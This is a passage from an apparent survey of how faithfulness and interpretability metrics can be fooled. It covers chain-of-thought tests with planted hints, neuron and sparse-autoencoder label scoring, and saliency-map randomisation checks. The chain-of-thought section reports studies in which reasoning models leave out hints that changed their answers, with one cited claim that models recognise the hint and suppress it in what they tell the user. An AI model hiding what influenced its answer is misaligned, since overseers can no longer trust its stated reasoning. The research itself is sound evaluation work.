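Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object more broadly that tests like the CT measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could compute its answer and its explanation in different ways, and the two could still match. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares these contributions. Copying the input generally shouldn't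 score well, because each copied word presumably depends mostly on its original, while an answer may depend on only a few words. Parcalabescu and Frank still class CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency.

### Planted hints in chains of thought

Tests of chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers, often plant a hint in the prompt. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added lines such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to exam questions and looked only at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

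This is recall again, so the CT's flaw could apply. Reasoning models often wrote two to five times as much as the others, and they might mention the hint only because they mention everything. Chua and Evans raise this objection themselves and take three precautions:

- The language model that judges the reasoning accepts only a statement that the hint changed the answer. Repeating the hint doesn't count, so a copied prompt would fail.
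- They also measure precision, which falls if a model claims to have been influenced when it wasn't, and combine it with recall in F1.
- They compare F1 with what a model would get by claiming influence at random.

The last precaution is necessary because a model that always claimed to be influenced would have an F1 between about 0.18 and 0.46, given that the hints typically switched 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. The reasoning models beat the random baseline on five of the seven kinds of hint, so their advantage isn't just a product of length, at least for those five.

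Later work has often gone back to measuring recall. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' thinking text acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. That may be right, but a keyword count also includes cases where a model only repeats its prompt while thinking, and final answers leave less room for such repetition.

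Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k samples acknowledges the hint, among samples where the answer switched. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, reached nearly 0.9 on the professor hint with 16 samples.

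This score can only rise with more samples, and it doesn't penalize needless mentions. A model that acknowledged the hint at random in 13% of its samples would also reach 0.9 with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava point out that extra samples barely helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so the score does separate some kinds of omission from others. It still can't show that a model acknowledges the professor more often when the professor's opinion mattered.

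### Tests with pictures, where silence also passes

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the CT and CCT to models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers use image-editing software to remove one object and check whether the explanation mentions it. Their version of the CT divides by all the pictures and counts a picture as a failure only if the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the object. The eight models scored between 0.86 and 0.96.

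With this formula, an explanation that mentions nothing can also score well. In a sample of 500 pictures, removing an object changed one model's answer 9.4% of the time when it answered before explaining. An explanation that mentioned no objects would therefore have scored 0.906, while the model scored 0.960 on the full dataset. An explanation that listed every object in the picture would have scored 1. The researchers recognise that the score saturates when few answers change, and they rely mainly on the correlational version, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.32. On both datasets, every model scored higher on that version when it explained after answering than when it reasoned first.

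### Training on the score

A model trained on the CT could learn to copy its input. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead used a reward based on the phi-CCT. The model received 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that wasn't influential, and 0 otherwise. They balanced the training data so that half of the insertions were influential, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would average 0.5.

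Training raised the phi-CCT of two 8-billion-parameter models from near zero to as much as 0.66 on the kinds of questions they were trained on. Cheah and colleagues measured what share of each explanation's words came from the prompt. This share didn't rise significantly when the models correctly mentioned an inserted word that had influenced the answer, so copying doesn't explain the gain. But the explanations became shorter, especially when they left the inserted word out. A short explanation is less likely to mention something by accident, but it gives a human overseer less context.

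Some of the gain may come from the models' decisions drifting towards old labels rather than from better explanations, because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training and didn't update this as the models changed. What the models learned was also fairly specific. Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on random inserted words, reached a phi-CCT of 0.18 on hints about what a user or teacher believed, but Qwen3 8B showed no transfer. Training on the hints didn't carry over to random words in the same way.

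## Neuron and feature labels that are too general

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. One of these neurons is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score for this neuron. That label has some content, since it rules out most words, but it wrongly implies that the neuron responds to "bus stop".

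To score a label, researchers compare two lists. One records how active the neuron is on each test input, and the other records whether the label applies to that input, according to human raters, an existing dataset or a language model. In Bills and colleagues' version, called simulation, GPT-4 reads the label and predicts the neuron's activity on every token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 published evaluation methods fit this two-list description. The methods differ mainly in the source of the second list and the metric used to compare the two.

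### The "pets" neuron

Suppose a neuron is tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the first three. Oikarinen and colleagues score four labels for this neuron by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the label applies, divided by the number where the neuron is active, the label applies, or both.

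| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" has perfect precision. Of these three metrics, only IoU ranks "pet" alone in first place. F1 would give the same result, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and so always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

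Perhaps the most common way to check labels with people is to show them the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so a label that is too general, such as "animal", would pass.

### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks for metrics. Both start from the correct label for a neuron and damage it at random:

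- **Missing Labels Test:** remove each input that the label covers with a probability of one half. The result behaves like a label that is too specific.
- **Extra Labels Test:** add random inputs until the label covers twice as many as before. The result behaves like a label that is too general.

A sound metric should give the damaged label a lower score. The researchers passed a metric if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons on both tests. They used real units from image and language models, and simulated neurons whose activity matches a concept exactly.

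Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting each list's average. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over every cut-off for deciding that a label applies. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels |
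|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Recall scores 0% on the Extra Labels Test, as expected. On the Missing Labels Test, precision falls for about half the units, but only by chance, because removing covered inputs at random leaves precision the same on average.

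These figures are averages over eight settings, and F1 and IoU did worse in one of them. On the Missing Labels Test, their scores fell for only 57% of neurons in the final layer of a network that recognises places. Only correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% on both tests in every setting.

When a real label is too general, the extra things it covers are related in meaning, as when a pets neuron is labeled "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels Test with real categories from WordNet, a database that organizes word meanings into broader and narrower categories. For each neuron tied to an ImageNet class, they replaced the correct label with the smallest category that contains it. Correlation fell for 99.6% of neurons and F1 for 99.8%, but recall did not fall for any.

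They call the results essentially identical to those with random labels, which is true of the metrics that pass. But the result for balanced accuracy rose from 0% with random labels to 64.5% with real categories, probably because of the size of the categories. Each class makes up 0.1% of the pictures, so adding one extra class to a perfect label lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, which is too little to count. Adding three lowers it by 0.0015, which counts but is unlikely to concern anyone reading the score.

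### Neurons with known functions

A second kind of test uses units whose function is known, mostly from the last layer of a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the wrong ones. A perfect metric gets 1, and guessing gets about 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and F1 and IoU (both 0.814). AUC got 0.765 and recall 0.672.

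Precision scored 0.804, almost as high as F1, so this test separates the metrics less sharply than the other two. The scores depend heavily on which wrong labels are available. In a setting that added 400 broader categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recall scored only 0.08, while correlation scored 0.94.

The test also exposed a flaw in cosine similarity. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a model that recognises birds. A constant like this has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it out. The other metrics didn't change, but cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 because it had started to match neurons with labels that apply to almost everything. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages, which makes it the best supported of the five. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that units in the last layer may differ systematically from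 those in the middle of a network.

### A rare feature and a label ten times too broad

Most metrics that fail do so because they handle rare concepts badly. This matters most for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their training deliberately makes each feature rare. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary.

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens. One label covers all 100 of those tokens, plus 900 on which the feature is inactive. A second label covers only 10 of the 100 and no other tokens.

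| Metric | Ten times too broad | Ten times too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | 0.9955 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Correlation | 0.31 | 0.32 |

F1 and correlation penalize the two mistakes almost equally. Balanced accuracy scores the narrow label barely above chance, but it scores the broad label as almost perfect because inactive tokens are so common.

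More generally, let γ be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and suppose a label covers all of them but is b times too broad. Then:

- F1 = 2 / (1 + b)
- correlation ≈ 1 / √b, if the feature is rare
- balanced accuracy = 1 − (b − 1) × γ / (2 × (1 − γ))

The feature's rarity doesn't affect F1 and barely affects correlation. But as γ shrinks, balanced accuracy approaches 1 for any given b. In this example, even a label a hundred times too broad would have a balanced accuracy of 0.95.

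### Sampling half the test from the top activations

Bills and colleagues used correlation, which passes both tests, but their scores still favoured broad labels because of how they chose the test inputs. The feature above would be active on about one token in a random sample of 1,000, and every prediction by GPT-4 costs money, so researchers often take half the test set from the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and half at random.

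Suppose the test set has 25 of the feature's most active tokens and 25 random ones. The feature then looks as if it were active on half of all text. Each random token has a 0.9% chance of being a false alarm for the broad label, so about 80% of such test sets contain no false alarms, and on those the label gets a perfect correlation. With one false alarm, the correlation is still 0.96. On the full 100,000 tokens, the label's correlation is 0.31. In Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments with this kind of sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of units on the Extra Labels Test.

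*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about Bills and colleagues' test sets, which had five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The paper's example is an imagined neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is only 0.5%, so the error nearly always goes unnoticed.

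They then checked 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that it covered, and placed these in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

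The labels were therefore too narrow as well as too broad. The sampling can explain both faults, because the random half of the test rarely includes a false alarm and the top half leaves out weaker activations. Huang and colleagues also set a strict standard by counting any activation above zero. Within this group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better label. However, all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect.

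Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can oversample active inputs if they correct for it afterwards. In the example, a test on all 100 active tokens and 1,000 inactive ones would find about nine false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.96 without the correction. But the 1,000 inactive tokens are a sample of 99,900, so each false alarm should count about a hundred times, which brings F1 back to 0.18.

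The correction also multiplies the judge's mistakes by a hundred. If a language model wrongly applies a perfect label to 1% of inactive tokens, the corrected precision is 0.09, and the label looks more than ten times too broad. For rare features, the corrected score is trustworthy only if the judge is extremely accurate.

### Generated inputs favour narrow labels

Another approach is to have a language or image model generate inputs that match the label, and compare the neuron's activity on these with its activity on ordinary inputs. If the generated inputs don't activate the neuron, the label is probably too broad or wrong. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature's existing label described web development instructions, but texts generated from it did not activate the feature. Texts generated from a new label, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it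 strongly.

But a label that is too narrow also does well. Every generated picture of a dog would activate the pets neuron, so "dog" would look perfect. The method treats the ordinary pictures as if the label didn't apply to them, although some of them show dogs too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this builds the Missing Labels Test into the method. Researchers who generate inputs therefore tend to use metrics that missing labels don't affect, such as the difference in average activity, and these metrics fail the test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did, and combining the two in F1.

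### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so most SAE researchers now use simpler tasks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ones. In detection, a judge model reads the label and several passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

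Their test sets had 100 passages that activate the feature, spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength, and 100 that don't. Including weak activations exposes narrow labels, which a test on the strongest activations alone would miss. When the model that writes the labels was given only the strongest examples, its labels were specific but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Giving it examples from the whole range produced labels that covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

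Detection penalizes an overly broad label less when the feature is rarer. The test passages are 32 tokens long, so if the 900 false alarms in the earlier example were scattered at random through the text, about a quarter of the inactive passages would contain one, and the broad label would get 87% accuracy. If the feature were a hundred times rarer and its label were again ten times too broad, accuracy would be 99.9%. Using F1 instead of accuracy wouldn't help, because half the test passages activate the feature by design.

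Some broad labels can pass fuzzing even more easily. For the "don't stop" neuron, correct examples mark "stop" and incorrect ones mark some other word, so a judge given the label "stop" can get every case right without knowing that "don't" matters. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both fuzzing and detection scores, because a label that names the right tokens but ignores their context should do worse on detection.

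Harder counterexamples would be a more direct fix. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. When its researchers instead used passages that activate the features most similar to the one under test, balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. This drop exaggerates the problem somewhat, because similar features are often active on the same passages, and the researchers didn't remove passages that also activated the feature under test.

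### The mix of test passages

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for SAEs, scores labels by a form of detection. It uses 14 passages for each feature: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in a way that favours strong activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as plain accuracy. If the random passages are all inactive, the null label "nothing" scores 10 out of 14, or 71%, and "anything" scores 29%.

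*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same benchmark but describes a different mix, with only two random passages and 12 chosen by activation. With that mix, "anything" scores 86% and "nothing" scores 14%. A label scoring 80% would beat both nulls under the original mix but score below "anything" under this one, so such scores are hard to interpret unless the mix and the null scores are reported with them.

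The test passages alone can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels. The software had cut each activating passage so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that exploited such patterns and never read the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. The models evidently didn't fully exploit these patterns, but a judge that learned to would give high scores to any label, however broad.

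*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses no negative examples. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, then describes the feature and gives it a score. Nothing it reads could show that a description is too broad. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) asks a model which of two images activates a feature more, a pairwise comparison like those behind AUC. A broad label can pass this test unless it also fits the less active image.

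### Scoring without labels, and scoring by effects

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate features without using labels. Their judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, and the accuracy of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with theirs at 0.84. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a model of protein structure. *CE-Bench* (2025) uses neither labels nor a judge, and instead compares features' activations on 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories.

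A label can't inflate the score on a test that doesn't use one. But such a test evaluates the feature, and people who use the feature will usually still want a label for it. The "don't stop" neuron would probably do well on intruder detection, since a judge could find the intruder just by noticing which passage lacks "stop", but that wouldn't make "stop" the right label.

Output-based tests change a feature and observe what the model does. In Paulo and colleagues' intervention score, the model writes text with and without the change, and a judge model estimates how likely the label is given each text:

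score = average of log p(label | changed text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text).

A label that fits any text, such as "words", should score about 0, because strengthening the feature doesn't make the label more likely. A moderately broad label can still score well. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about dogs, the label "animals" becomes more likely too. The score is useful for features that are hard to describe by their inputs. For example, one feature made the model produce words about reputation but got a detection score of only 0.6.

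Another output-based test, RAVEL, also grades the features and not their labels. It checks whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others. In the example from Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, the changed model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

### When a feature really is broad

Some features respond to a wide range of inputs, and a general label is correct for them. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for personal pronouns of every kind. A metric that gave all general labels low scores would underrate the correct label for this feature.

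F1, IoU and correlation penalise a label for not matching the neuron's activity, so a broad label can still score well if the neuron responds broadly. If the pets neuron were active on all six pictures, "animal" would have an IoU of 1 and "pet" only 0.5. The heatmap score ADCC penalises size itself, so it marks down a large heatmap even if the network did rely on that many pixels. Researchers can directly measure where a neuron is active, but not which pixels a network relied on.

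The objection does apply to judges that assess breadth from the wording. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a judge give 3 points to a useful but moderately broad label and 1 to an unusably broad one, and tells it to be wary of words like "things" and "terms". The judge sees only examples that activate the feature, so it can't check whether a general label also covers inputs that don't activate it, and it may mark down a label that is general and correct.

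A feature's breadth also depends on how strong an activation has to be to count. A feature might be strongly active on pets and weakly active on other animals. Paulo and Belrose found evidence that weak and strong activations often differ in meaning. They showed the language model Llama 3.1 70B four passages with very strong activations of a feature and one with a very weak activation of the same feature. The model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

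For neurons in the middle of a network, Oikarinen and colleagues counted only the top 0.5% of inputs as active. If a neuron really responds to 5% of inputs, a label that covers exactly those inputs counts as ten times too broad and gets an F1 of 0.18.

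## Scores that survive when the model is randomised

To catch explanations that would fit a different model equally well, researchers can change the model on purpose and see whether the explanation changes with it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for heatmaps:

- In the model randomisation test, they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap for the same picture again. They either start at the layer nearest the output and work down until nothing learned is left, or randomise one layer at a time.
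- In the data randomisation test, they shuffle the training labels so that the labels have nothing to do with the pictures, and train a second network until it has memorised over 95% of them. On new pictures this network can only guess. They then compare its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same when the network has learned randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmap can't have shown how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

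### Which heatmaps changed

The simplest heatmap is the gradient, which shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. Guided Backprop computes a similar quantity but sets negative values to zero at each layer as it works back to the image, which makes the maps look much cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map.

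Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large ImageNet network, which they randomised in 17 steps, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer.

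Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, Integrated Gradients, does something similar with gradients averaged over faded copies of the picture. With both, a bird in the picture stayed recognisable after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the pixel scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, were scrambled almost immediately.

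The picture itself can produce this result. Suppose a digit covers a fifth of a picture, with its pixels at 1 and the background at 0, and we have two unrelated sets of normally distributed random gradients. Multiplying each set by the picture gives two maps that are both 0 in the background. The expected correlation between the maps is 0.58 if we ignore the signs and 0 if we keep them.

The maps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the structure of image networks. Their example is a network with one layer, which slides a 3 × 3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions gave a positive result. In an area of even colour, all nine give the same result, so neighbouring pixels get the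 same gradient. At an edge the results differ, and a line appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

An edge map of a bird is easy to mistake for an explanation because it outlines whatever part of the bird the network might have used. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias, and conclude that people can't tell by looking at the maps which methods act like edge detectors.

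### When the object is the only thing in the picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures may have caused some of these failures. A picture from the standard digit dataset contains only a digit. A trained network's heatmap should mark the digit, and a random network's may well mark it too, since nothing else in the picture could affect the output. The two maps would then match even if the method were faithful to both networks.

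In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. For a picture x, the effect of training on the heatmap is

Σ over tasks t of Pr(t | x) × (map for a network trained on t − map for a random network).

Adebayo and colleagues' test includes only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere a random one would not:

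- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. On whole digits, Guided Backprop's map for this network clearly differed from its map for a random network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. The maps marked the right object for each.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. After training, Guided Backprop marked only the espresso. For a random network it marked both.

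Plain gradients passed these tests too. Yona and Greenfeld compare example maps by eye, which is weaker evidence than a similarity score over many pictures. But a few clear cases are enough to show that Guided Backprop's maps depend at least partly on the network.

This result rebuts the most serious criticism of Guided Backprop, but it also makes the test less useful. If both methods pass when the tasks are chosen well, the test gives no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between most existing methods.

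### Why an accurate heatmap can stay the same

A second reply concerns the randomisation itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backprop did poorly on model randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients in a deletion test that blurred the highest-ranked regions of a picture. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed the same pattern. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it.

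They give three reasons why a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random.

First, the lower layers may already have dropped part of the picture. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the upper part. If φ doesn't depend on a pixel, then g(φ(x)) doesn't either, whatever g is. In one photograph, the surface of a lake was irrelevant both before and after randomisation, so an accurate heatmap has to leave it dark both times.

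Second, many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The network was still doing much the same thing, so its heatmap should not have changed much either.

Third, strong activations tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove that the chance that random weights make the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. So regions that strongly activate the lower layers, such as a face or the outline of a fish, remain prominent.

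All three reasons apply while some layers are intact, but they don't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is random, which is what Adebayo and colleagues reported for Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld's objection is the relevant one for that result.

### Noise gets an excellent score

The most damaging objection is that a heatmap of random noise passes. Researchers often compare the two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch. One of its factors is

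(2 × covariance of the two patches + c) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + c),

where c is a small constant. Identical patches get 1. If each patch has a variance of 0.05 and c is 0.001, two patches of unrelated noise get about 0.01. An accurate map that keeps some of its structure, with a covariance of 0.02, gets 0.41. Lower similarity counts as better, so noise wins. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no map can be expected to beat one whose patches are uncorrelated.

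This matters for real methods because gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A gradient map may therefore change a lot partly because it got noisier, and the score can't be used to separate this effect from dependence on what the network learned.

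A null explanation would look less suspicious if its noise were the same on every run. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and displays the resulting noise as a heatmap. The same network always produces the same map, but changing a single weight changes the map completely, so the program passes both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. It also gets the best possible max-sensitivity because it ignores the picture, even though its map can't show anyone which pixels the network used.

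The randomisation tests catch explanations that are the same for every model, but an explanation can differ between models and still be vacuous. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues themselves presented the tests as a way to rule methods out.

Researchers have nevertheless treated passing the sanity checks as a goal. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods by making the classes compete for each pixel and zeroing out irrelevant pixels, after which both methods pass. The paper claims only that the changes "possibly" improve the quality of the maps, and calls for tests that disrupt the network less.

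### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first, Smooth MPRT (a version of the model parameter randomisation test), averages the heatmaps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before making the comparison. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that intact lower layers can't preserve the structure of the picture. Averaging removes much of the noise that had helped gradient methods, and their scores got worse. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

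The second repair, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is

(ξ for the random network − ξ for the trained network) / ξ for the trained network.

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so an accurate heatmap of it should be less orderly. If 90% of the trained network's map falls in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy ξ is 0.33. If the random network's map is spread evenly over four bins, ξ is 1.39, and the score is about 3.3. A heatmap of pure noise has about the same ξ for both networks, so it scores about 0.

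Random maps scored lower than under the original test, but they weren't always last. In some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them. Guided Backprop now ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result.

The entropy that Efficient MPRT measures depends only on how often each value occurs in a heatmap, not on where. Randomly shuffling the values in a good heatmap among its pixels therefore destroys all information about which parts of the picture mattered, but leaves the score unchanged.

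Hedström and colleagues tested the reliability of all three versions by making small changes, which should not affect a metric's results, and disruptive ones, which should. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the repaired versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74 and the original between 0.52 and 0.69. A repaired version scored highest in each of the 16 comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error. Smooth MPRT needs at least 50 times as many heatmaps as the original. Efficient MPRT needs only two per picture, but things like the size of the object may affect it.

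All ten real methods changed to some extent when the network was randomised, so by Binder and colleagues' standard they all pass.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models. A model starts from an embedding for each token, which is a vector that stands for that token wherever it occurs. There were five versions:

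- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers replace all the weights, including the embeddings, with the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings
- the model as it was before any training
- a control with all its trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token enters as a new random vector.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then acted as the judge in a fuzzing test. The score was the AUC.

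At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped across layers, while the control's scores were close to chance. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was also broadly similar for trained and random models. Changing the size of the SAEs or training them on ten times as much text didn't alter the pattern in the models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

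There are exceptions. In the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower auto-interpretability scores than the trained one, and earlier researchers had found that the score separates trained from random single-layer transformers. SAEs also recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models of chess games than from random ones. One common SAE score measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations. This score makes sense only for a trained model, because a random model predicts text badly even with its original activations.

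The auto-interpretability score also barely changed when the SAE itself was flawed. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion-parameter model with a very small dictionary and only four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their features had similar auto-interpretability scores.

### A measure of abstractness

The features did differ in kind. Those from random models mostly responded to a single token each, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small". One responded to the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in the surname "Dovlatov" and in "superlativeness". Llama's label for it began by listing common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts", which describes a large part of the language.

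Heap and colleagues measured this difference with another entropy. They took the passages that activate a feature most strongly, added up the feature's activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. This entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "papers" and log 7, or about 1.95, for one that is equally active on the names of the seven days of the week.

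In trained models, this entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it stayed lower and features didn't become more complex with depth. So the measure distinguishes trained models from random ones, which the auto-interpretability score had failed to do.

Entropy can't replace the auto-interpretability score, though. The control had consistently high entropy because its features responded to no token in particular. A feature that responds to seven unrelated words gets 1.95, the same as the weekday feature. The trained model differed from the control in that some of its features had both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and a label still predicted where they would activate. Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary and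 don't claim that it captures abstractness directly.

### Random networks preserve real structure

A good reply to these results is that a random network's activations still contain information about the text. If an SAE finds a feature for "papers" in them, that feature is really there, and both the label "papers" and its high score would be correct.

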